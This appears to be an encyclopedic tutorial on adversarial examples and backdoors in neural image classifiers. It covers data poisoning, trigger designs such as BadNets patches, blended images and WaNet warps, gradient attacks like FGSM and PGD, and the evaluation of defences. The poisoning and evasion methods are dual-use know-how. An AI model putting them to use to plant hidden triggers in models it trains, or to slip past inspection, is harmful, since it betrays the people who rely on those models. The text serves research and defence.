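# Adversarial examples and backdoors in neural network classifiers

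## Classifiers, adversarial examples and backdoors

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "frog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can make such a network fail in two ways. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained network misclassify it, and it works on networks that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor is a response that an attacker has built into the network. The network behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it returns the label the attacker chose.

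Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such examples by numerical optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a method for finding them in a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Research on backdoors began a few years later from a worry about supply chains, because many users pay a cloud company to train their network or download one that a stranger has trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a dishonest trainer could return a network that passes the customer's accuracy tests but misclassifies images containing a secret sticker.

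### What a classifier computes

A network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, x, which gives the red, green and blue values of every pixel, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, x contains 3,072 numbers. The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function; the results are called activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest probability. The weights and constants are adjustable, and θ stands for all of them together.

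A loss function L(x, y, θ) measures how badly the network does on a picture x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 yields about 4.6. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over n training pictures as small as possible:

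θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats.

The same calculation can be done with the weights held fixed and the picture varied. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. If the entries for three pixel values are 2, −1 and 0.5, then raising the first value by 0.01, lowering the second by 0.01 and raising the third by 0.01 increases the loss by roughly 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.035. An attacker follows this gradient upwards to make the network worse at one picture, whereas the trainer followed the gradient with respect to the weights downwards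 to make the network better at all of them.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures how slight a change to an image is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. For a change of (0.01, −0.03, 0.02) to three pixel values, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0001 + 0.0009 + 0.0004), or about 0.037.

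The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of a change can differ widely. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small picture by 8/255, or about 0.03, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. Turning a square of 3 × 3 pixels from black to white gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 norm of about 5.2. People may hardly notice either change, so a norm is only a rough measure of visibility. A small patch can also fall far outside the limits within which researchers usually look for adversarial examples.

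### Defining the two attacks

Let x be a picture that the network f classifies correctly as y. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, the norm of δ is at most ε, and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must equal a particular wrong class c. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced the target class, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues fixed an ℓ∞ budget. In the best-known demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the classification made by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. This ε matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

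A backdoor is a property of the model, so its definition has to cover many inputs at once. Write T(x) for the picture x with the trigger applied, and c for the target class, the answer that the attacker wants. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, set three conditions, in which a, b and d are small numbers:

- The backdoored model classifies clean pictures correctly with probability at least 1 − a.
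- It assigns triggered pictures T(x) to class c with probability at least 1 − b.
- A model that nobody has tampered with assigns triggered pictures to class c with probability at most d.

Many definitions include only the first two conditions, although Gu and colleagues already required the backdoored model to answer differently from an honestly trained one. The third condition matters because if a pattern already makes an untampered model predict class c, the attacker has found an adversarial perturbation and may have planted very little. Wang and Zhao argue that this is true of several published attacks on knowledge distillation, the practice of training a small model to imitate a large one.

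| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training, while the model is in use | Before or during training, or by editing the finished weights; later, to present the trigger |
| What the attacker can change | The input only, within the budget ε | The training data or the weights, and later the input |
| Fixed or made for each input | Usually computed afresh for each input | Usually one trigger for every input |
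| Where the pattern comes from | The model's own weaknesses dictate it | The attacker picks it |

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that the last row matters most in practice, because the attacker can pick whichever trigger is easiest to carry into a physical scene and most reliable under changes of angle and lighting. For example, earlier researchers had designed adversarial glasses that fooled face recognition, but each wearer needed a specially made pair. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor that responds to ordinary glasses, so anyone who knows the trigger can wear the same pair.

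Both columns have exceptions. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that fools a model on most inputs even though no one has tampered with the model, and some backdoors compute a new trigger for each picture.

### Planting a backdoor with poisoned data

An attacker who fully controls training can do almost anything to the weights. Most research assumes a weaker attacker who slips some altered examples into the training data and lets the victim train as usual. The poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set that the attacker has altered.

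In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures from various classes, relabels them as the target class and puts them into the training set. The network must then learn to label pictures of sevens and fours as "zero", for example, and the trigger is the only clue they share. Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label on no more than 0.09% of triggered pictures. They also trained a detector of American road signs to classify stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs, which it did more than 90% of the time. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph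 of a real stop sign bearing a yellow Post-it note. This backdoor was less well hidden. With a picture of a bomb as the sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

The attacker may need very few poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues added 57 pictures of faces with purple sunglasses to about 600,000 others, and the network then classified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the target person. The attack is somewhat less impressive than that ratio suggests, because the data covered 1,283 people with fewer than 500 pictures each on average, so the poisoned pictures made up roughly a tenth of those labeled as the target.

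Wrong labels are also the method's weak point, because a person who looks at the data can see them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) poisoned 100 of 50,000 training pictures, then tried to find them as a defender would. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, ranked the suspect pictures by its loss and looked at the 300 with the highest loss. About 20 of the poisoned pictures were among them.

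Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every label correct. The obvious way to do it is to put the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, and that fails: at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got an attack success rate above 50% for just one class. A network that can recognise a bird by its wings has little reason to learn anything about a mark in the corner. Their remedy was to spoil the wings. Before applying the trigger, they replaced each picture x with

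x_adv = arg max of L(x′, y, θ) over all x′ within distance ε of x

which is an adversarial example against a separate network that they had trained beforehand. (They found it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, a method that takes repeated small gradient steps within the budget.) The picture still looks like a bird to a person and still has the label "bird", but its usual features have become unreliable, so the network in training leans on the trigger.

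### Four kinds of trigger

**The BadNets patch.** The attacker overwrites a few pixels with a fixed pattern t. A mask m marks the place, with the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere:

x′ = (1−m)x + m·t

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the picture keeps its own values outside the patch and takes those of t inside it. A common patch is a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the lower right corner. For larger photographs, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a 20 × 20 square.

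**The Blended image.** Chen and colleagues mixed a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random coloured dots, faintly into the whole of the first:

x′ = (1−α)x + α·t

With α = 0.2, a mid-grey value of 0.5 under a white part of t becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Each pixel value changes by α(t − x), which is at most α in magnitude, so a blended trigger has a small ℓ∞ norm, whereas a patch has a large one. Because the attack success rate rises with α, the attacker can use a faint blend in the training data, where someone might notice it, and a stronger one after training.

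*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran drew random displacements on a coarse grid (4 × 4 in their experiments), scaled them to a chosen strength and interpolated smoothly between them to get a displacement for every pixel. Each pixel of the new picture then takes its colour from a slightly shifted place in the old one. The displacements are the same for every picture, but the resulting pixel changes differ.

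In the first trials, the networks learned traces in single pixels and ignored the warp. Nguyen and Tran therefore also trained them on pictures that were warped with altered displacements and correctly labelled, so that only the exact warp would trigger the backdoor. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, their network classified 94.15% of clean pictures correctly and assigned 99.55% of warped ones to the target class. Human inspectors missed 38.6% of the warped pictures, compared with 8.7% of the patched ones.

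**Input-specific triggers** differ from picture to picture. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a second network, the generator, takes a picture x and produces a pattern for it. Nguyen and Tran trained the classifier and generator together, with a penalty that keeps the patterns from becoming alike. They also trained the classifier to label pictures correctly when they carried another picture's trigger. On CIFAR-10, the right trigger worked on 99.32% of pictures. The classifier still recognised 88.16% of pictures with another picture's trigger, about six points below its accuracy on clean pictures, so the triggers were largely but not completely specific to their pictures. This attack requires control of the training process, whereas the one by Li and colleagues requires only poisoning the data. Their generator hides a short text string in each picture as faint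 noise, which differs between pictures.

### Measures and datasets

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget ε. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which leaves a robust accuracy of 10.6%. This figure is an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it.

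The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = c, given that y ≠ c ]

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), omits the condition y ≠ c from its formula, so pictures that already belong to the target class count as successes. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that does nothing would score about 10%. Differences like this between papers, and in their poisoning rates and models, led to *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared test suite that ran 20 attacks and 32 defences under common settings, for a total of 11,492 pairings.

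Most of the experiments use one of four collections of pictures:

| Dataset | Contents | Usual image size | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects, animals and plants | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 32 × 32, after resizing | 3,072 | 43 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds | 224 × 224, after resizing | 150,528 | 1,000 |

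Work on backdoors often uses only part of ImageNet; Li and colleagues took 200 of its classes.

### Why researchers study the two together

A company that downloads a model can't detect a backdoor by measuring accuracy on clean images, because the attacker has taken care to preserve that accuracy. The company also doesn't know the trigger, but it can search for a small change that makes the model assign images from other classes to one particular class. The same search finds targeted adversarial examples, which are common in ordinary networks, so finding such a change doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

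A successful search is therefore ambiguous. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives the example of a cat image changed so that the model classifies it as a dog. The change may have exploited what the model learned from the trigger, or just what it normally recognizes as a dog. An unsuccessful search does little to rule out a backdoor, since the same paper concludes that one can exist even when adversarial examples are not classified as its target class. Attackers also benefit from the overlap between adversarial examples and backdoors. Turner and colleagues used adversarial examples to plant a backdoor, and Nguyen and Tran say one advantage of their input-specific triggers is that defenders can hardly tell them from adversarial noise.

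It is much less clear whether a fix for one problem would help with the other. Gu and colleagues expected that it would not. They regarded adversarial examples as bugs in models that no one has tampered with, which better methods might one day remove, whereas a backdoored network does what networks are designed to do, which is to detect a feature of the input and respond to it.

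## How gradients are used to find a small perturbation that changes the answer

Searches for adversarial examples and for unknown triggers both start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Trying every combination of small changes to thousands of pixel values is impossible, so the gradient is used instead. It takes only a short calculation, but it is accurate only close to the starting picture.

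### A single step

Write g for the gradient of L(x, y, θ) with respect to the picture x. For a small change δ, a first-order expansion gives

L(x + δ, y, θ) ≈ L(x, y, θ) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can't alter the first term, so the task is to make the remaining sum as large as the budget allows. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The product gᵢδᵢ is then largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

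δ = ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss rises by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately.

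Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that limit only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

A model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. A logistic model computes one score, here

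z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.5

and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.6 and the probability about 0.65, so the model answers "class 1", which we take to be correct. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, or about (−0.71, 0.35, −1.06). Only the signs matter. With ε = 0.15 the attacker lowers the first value, raises the second and lowers the third, which gives (0.35, 0.65, 0.05). The new score is

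0.70 − 0.65 + 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.3

and the probability of class 1 drops to about 0.43, so the answer changes. The score fell by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.9, and no other change within the budget could lower it further. An ℓ2 budget of 0.15 would not have been enough: the best step lowers the score by 0.15 × √14 ≈ 0.56 and leaves it just above zero.

For a logistic model, the sign step is exactly the change within the ℓ∞ budget that most increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the step is only a good guess, but it is often enough to change the answer. In one demonstration, GoogLeNet labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision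 in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces these figures.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual method of attack. With an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each value of the picture.
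2. Compute the gradient at the current picture, and move every value by a small step α according to the sign of its entry.
3. Project: if a value is now more than ε from the original, return it to the edge of the allowed range. (Under an ℓ2 budget the gradient step uses g/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it has become longer.)
4. Clip: set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
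5. Go back to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds or until the loss stops rising.

With α = 0.1 and no random start, the first step on the earlier three-input model leads to (0.4, 0.6, 0.1). The second would lead to (0.3, 0.7, 0), but the projection brings it back to (0.35, 0.65, 0.05), the same point that the single-step method reached. The extra steps gain nothing here because the model is linear, but they can strengthen the attack a great deal on a nonlinear model.

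A search like this could get stuck on a poor local peak of the loss. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The end points lay far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but granted that rare, much higher peaks might exist.

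### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

The attacker can run PGD in two forms, which differ in the label and in the sign of the step:

Untargeted: x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y, θ))

Targeted at class c: x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓL(x, c, θ))

In the untargeted form the attacker raises the loss on the correct label y and accepts any other answer. In the targeted form the attacker lowers the loss on a chosen label c, and only the answer c counts as success. With two classes these come to the same thing. With a thousand they can differ enormously, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found when they attacked an ImageNet classifier and let each method use as large a change as it needed:

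| Attack (ℓ∞) | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated steps, no random start | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner's own | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repeated steps needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.004 to reach some wrong class, but 0.03 to reach the least likely one.

An untargeted search does not treat the wrong classes equally. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient, in which zᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability:

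∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over all i ≠ y

In an untargeted attack, a wrong class with probability 0.001 has a weight of only 0.001 in the gradient, so the search drifts towards wrong classes that already have a high probability. The targeted loss gives the score of the target class c a weight of 1 − p_c, which is close to 1 for an unlikely class. A targeted attack may therefore easily reach a class in which an untargeted attack never ends. The class in which an untargeted attack ends tells us something about the model, whereas a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the class, shows whether the model can be made to output that class and how large a change this takes.

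Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, so it is harder for a defender to claim robustness to untargeted attacks. On ImageNet they used random targets, because an untargeted attack can succeed by causing a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

An untargeted attack can do worse than targeted ones, even though any targeted success also counts as an untargeted success. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack with targeted runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. The targeted runs left a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. For one model, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted runs.

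### The smallest change that works

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. A second family of attacks searches for the smallest δ that changes the answer. For a linear model, the ℓ2 length of this δ is the absolute value of the score divided by the ℓ2 length of the weight vector, which is 0.6/√14 ≈ 0.16 in the three-input example. In the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which gives 0.6/6 = 0.1. The attack with ε = 0.15 therefore moved each value 50% more than necessary.

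*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula repeatedly. The algorithm treats the network as linear around the current picture, computes the distance to the boundary with each other class, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2%, because otherwise the picture can end up exactly on the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the ℓ2 norm of the change averaged 0.19% of the picture's own norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the sign method aims at a small ℓ∞ norm and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it with a single ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the pictures.

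Carlini and Wagner built a targeted attack of this kind. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ · max( max over i ≠ c of Zᵢ − Z_c, −κ )

where Zᵢ is the score of class i for the altered picture, before softmax. The second term is positive as long as some other class beats c, and it stops falling once c leads by the margin κ. If λ is too small the attack fails, and if λ is too large the change becomes bigger than necessary, so they search for the smallest λ that works. On their CIFAR-10 network the average ℓ2 change needed to reach a random target was 0.33, about a fifth of the length of a shift of every value by 8/255.

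This distance is from the picture to the nearest point the attack found at which the model gives a different answer (or, for a targeted attack, the answer c). The distances for a whole test set give the robust accuracy at every budget ε, which is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and whose distance exceeds ε. Neither attack guarantees the true minimum, so the distances are upper bounds that a better search could lower.

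### Why a failed attack proves little

Anyone can easily verify a successful attack by feeding the altered picture to the model. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget, or only that the search didn't find one. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated the second case with defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks on models trained this way succeeded on every picture they tried.

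The defence had made the network's scores roughly a hundred times larger. Multiplying the three-input model's weights and bias by 100 shows the effect. The score becomes 60, and the boundary is still 0.1 away. But the probability of class 1 now differs from 1 by only about 10⁻²⁶, so a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, as is its sign, so the attack leaves the input unchanged.

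This is gradient masking: the adversarial examples remain, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018 and found the problem in seven. They broke six of those completely and one partly. They describe three causes, each with a remedy:

- Some defences pass the picture through an operation that has no useful gradient, such as a cleaning step. The attacker runs the operation normally and, when computing the gradient, pretends that it left the picture unchanged.
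- If a defence makes random changes to the picture or the network, one gradient is unreliable, and the attacker averages over many draws.
- Long chains of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

They also list signs that a reported robustness figure should not be trusted. A single-step attack may beat PGD, or an attack without gradients may beat one with full access to the model. The success rate may barely rise with ε, or it may stay below 100% even with an unlimited budget, which would let an attacker replace the whole picture with another. Random sampling may also find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

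### AutoAttack and current practice

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated figures on two ordinary features of PGD, the fixed step size and the standard loss. Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same method aimed at nine target classes in turn, with a loss that divides differences between scores by another such difference, so that multiplying all the scores by 100 has no effect;
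- FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. On 49 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.5% under the first attack and zero under the second. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Their conjecture about PGD thus held up fairly well for a network trained to resist PGD, but badly for many others.

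AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It can still give considerably lower scores than plain PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scores 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and recent work supports this. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives each real class a dummy twin. The classifier is trained to assign adversarial examples to the twin of their correct class, and the system then converts the twin back to the real class. AutoAttack pushes pictures out of the correct class, but many land in its twin, so the final answer is still correct. When Yu and colleagues attacked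 the correct class and its twin together, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.6% to 29.5%.

An attack's performance also depends on the software library used to run it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, benchmarked 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. The PGD variant in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Even well-established defences need checking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, cites evidence that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

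Evaluators now expect a defence to be tested with several kinds of attack, a check that the attacks have converged, and at least one attack adapted to that defence, as summarised in the checklist in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Adapting an attack to the defence takes the most labour. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also had language models try to write the attacks, and the best system of early 2025 succeeded against 21% of real research implementations.

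### Attacks without access to the gradient

An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the classifier's answers cannot compute the gradient directly. Estimating it by changing each value slightly in turn would take about 3,072 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 picture. Square Attack avoids this by trying random changes and keeping those that help, which requires the classifier's scores but not its weights. HopSkipJump needs only the final label. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes HopSkipJump as combining a binary search for the decision boundary with an estimate of the gradient's direction.

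The attacker can also train a substitute model, use PGD to find an adversarial example for it, and submit that example to the real target. This often works on ordinary networks but works poorly on networks trained to resist attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists black-box attacks that succeeded on about 0.4% to 1.4% of images against four strong ImageNet models, while AutoAttack succeeded on 26% to 28%, so testing with only those black-box attacks would have made the models look almost invulnerable.

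### Hard cases for the definition

The formal definition of an adversarial example compares the model's answer with y, the correct label of the original picture. If the change alters what the picture shows, y may no longer be the correct label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey. No classifier could then recover the digits, yet the definition would count each error against the model. Conversely, a model that still answers "cat" after someone has replaced the cat with a dog would count as robust. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the norm as a stand-in for visual similarity, and robustness within the norm budget as necessary but not sufficient.

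A large, visible change, such as a white patch on a stop sign, can fall outside the definition even if it doesn't change the true class. If the patch makes the model classify the sign as a speed limit sign, the error is just as serious, but robust accuracy at the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

Random noise is the opposite case, small enough but not deliberate. Each input of the three-input model can be moved up or down by exactly 0.15, which gives eight combinations. One changes the answer, one puts the score at exactly zero, and six leave the answer unchanged. With 3,072 values, random signs almost never line up with the gradient. A picture misclassified because of random noise does satisfy the formula, but it is better counted as an ordinary error, because resistance to noise is a poor guide to resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained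 a network on digits with random noise added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, only about three percentage points less than a network trained without the noise.

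## Why a small perturbation is enough

An attacker can use the gradient to find a nearby adversarial example, but the gradient doesn't explain why one exists nearby. A network that recognises most new photographs could in principle leave a wide margin around each of them. An explanation also has to account for transfer, in which an adversarial example computed for one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks with different architectures, and between networks trained on different parts of the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured a demanding form of transfer on CIFAR-10. He used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to push pictures into a chosen wrong class, then showed them to a second network trained from a different random start. The second network gave the same wrong answer 52.1% of the time, and 82.5%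 of the time for ℓ2 perturbations of length 2.5, which would be unlikely if the two networks had unrelated flaws.

### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and gives an example a score of 2, where a positive score means class 1. An attacker changes every input by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers it by only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 3, to −1, so the model no longer predicts class 1. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be only 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03.

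If the weights have average size m, changing each of n inputs by ε shifts the score by εmn in the worst case and by roughly εm√n when the signs of the changes are random. The worst-case shift is about 55 times as large as the random one for a CIFAR-10 image and about 390 times as large for an ImageNet image. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value but not the combined effect of the changes on the score.

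This explains the behaviour of deep networks only if they are roughly linear around each picture and spread their weights over many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers choose nearly linear building blocks because these make networks easier to train. The success of the single-step attack is further evidence. With ε = 0.1, it raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network to 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. But near-linearity is not a complete explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that some adversarial examples lie where the network is clearly not linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

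The linear argument also does not explain why a network would rely on inputs that each carry very weak evidence. If the 10,000-input model has no constant term, a score of 2 means that the inputs favour the correct class by 0.02 on average, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The attack succeeds because it changes each input by 0.03, which is more than 0.02. If the average had been 0.1, the score would have been 10 and the same attack would have reduced it to 7. Adding more inputs of the same kind increases the evidence and the damage in the same proportion, so high dimension is dangerous only when the evidence from each input is very weak.

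Transfer also requires the two models' weights to mostly agree in sign. Suppose a second model also has weights of ±0.01 and gives the same example a score of 2. The perturbation made for the first model changes the second model's answer only if their weights have the same sign on more than about 83% of the inputs. Models that learned the same task from similar data might agree that closely, but the fact that small changes add up doesn't guarantee it.

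### The geometry of high-dimensional space

A second group of arguments makes no assumptions about the network. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2019) argue that for certain data distributions, every possible decision boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs.

Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a classifier assigns half of all inputs to class A and half to class B. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least 98% of the inputs in either class lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of the other class, wherever the boundary is. The typical input has a length of √3,072, or about 55, so a change of about 4% of its length is enough to cross the boundary. Such a small change is enough because these inputs vary a great deal in total but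 very little along any single direction, and crossing a boundary requires movement in only one direction.

Nobody could train a robust classifier for such data. But as Ilyas and colleagues point out, people have trained reasonably robust classifiers for photographs. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 0.0% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network of the same design had 70.9% after adversarial training, which replaces the original pictures with perturbed ones. Both networks had 3,072 inputs and the same data, so geometry can't account for the difference. The theorem also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, because it implies that each classifier has a nearby boundary but not that any two share the same one.

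A small error rate under large random noise also implies that an adversarial example is nearby, if the decision boundary is flat. Suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel value causes an error 1% of the time. The boundary must then be about 0.23 from the original image, even though the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. Ilyas and colleagues accept this link, but note that it doesn't explain why the errors under noise occur.

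### A boundary that lies close to the data

Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, and many researchers picture them as a thin curved sheet, or manifold, in the space of all images. Training images all lie on this sheet, so they determine where the classifier's decision boundary crosses it, but they constrain the boundary much less elsewhere. Tanay and Griffin (2016) suggested that the boundary may tilt until it runs almost along the sheet, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

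A boundary can classify every point correctly and still pass very close to them. Suppose class A is at (−1, 0), class B is at (1, 0), and the boundary is x₁ + kx₂ = 0. This boundary classifies both points correctly for every k, because their second coordinate is zero. But its distance from either point is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 for k = 0 and only 0.05 for k = 20. Tanay and Griffin attributed such tilted boundaries to overfitting, in which a network picks up accidental correlations in the training set and gives large weights to directions in which real data barely vary.

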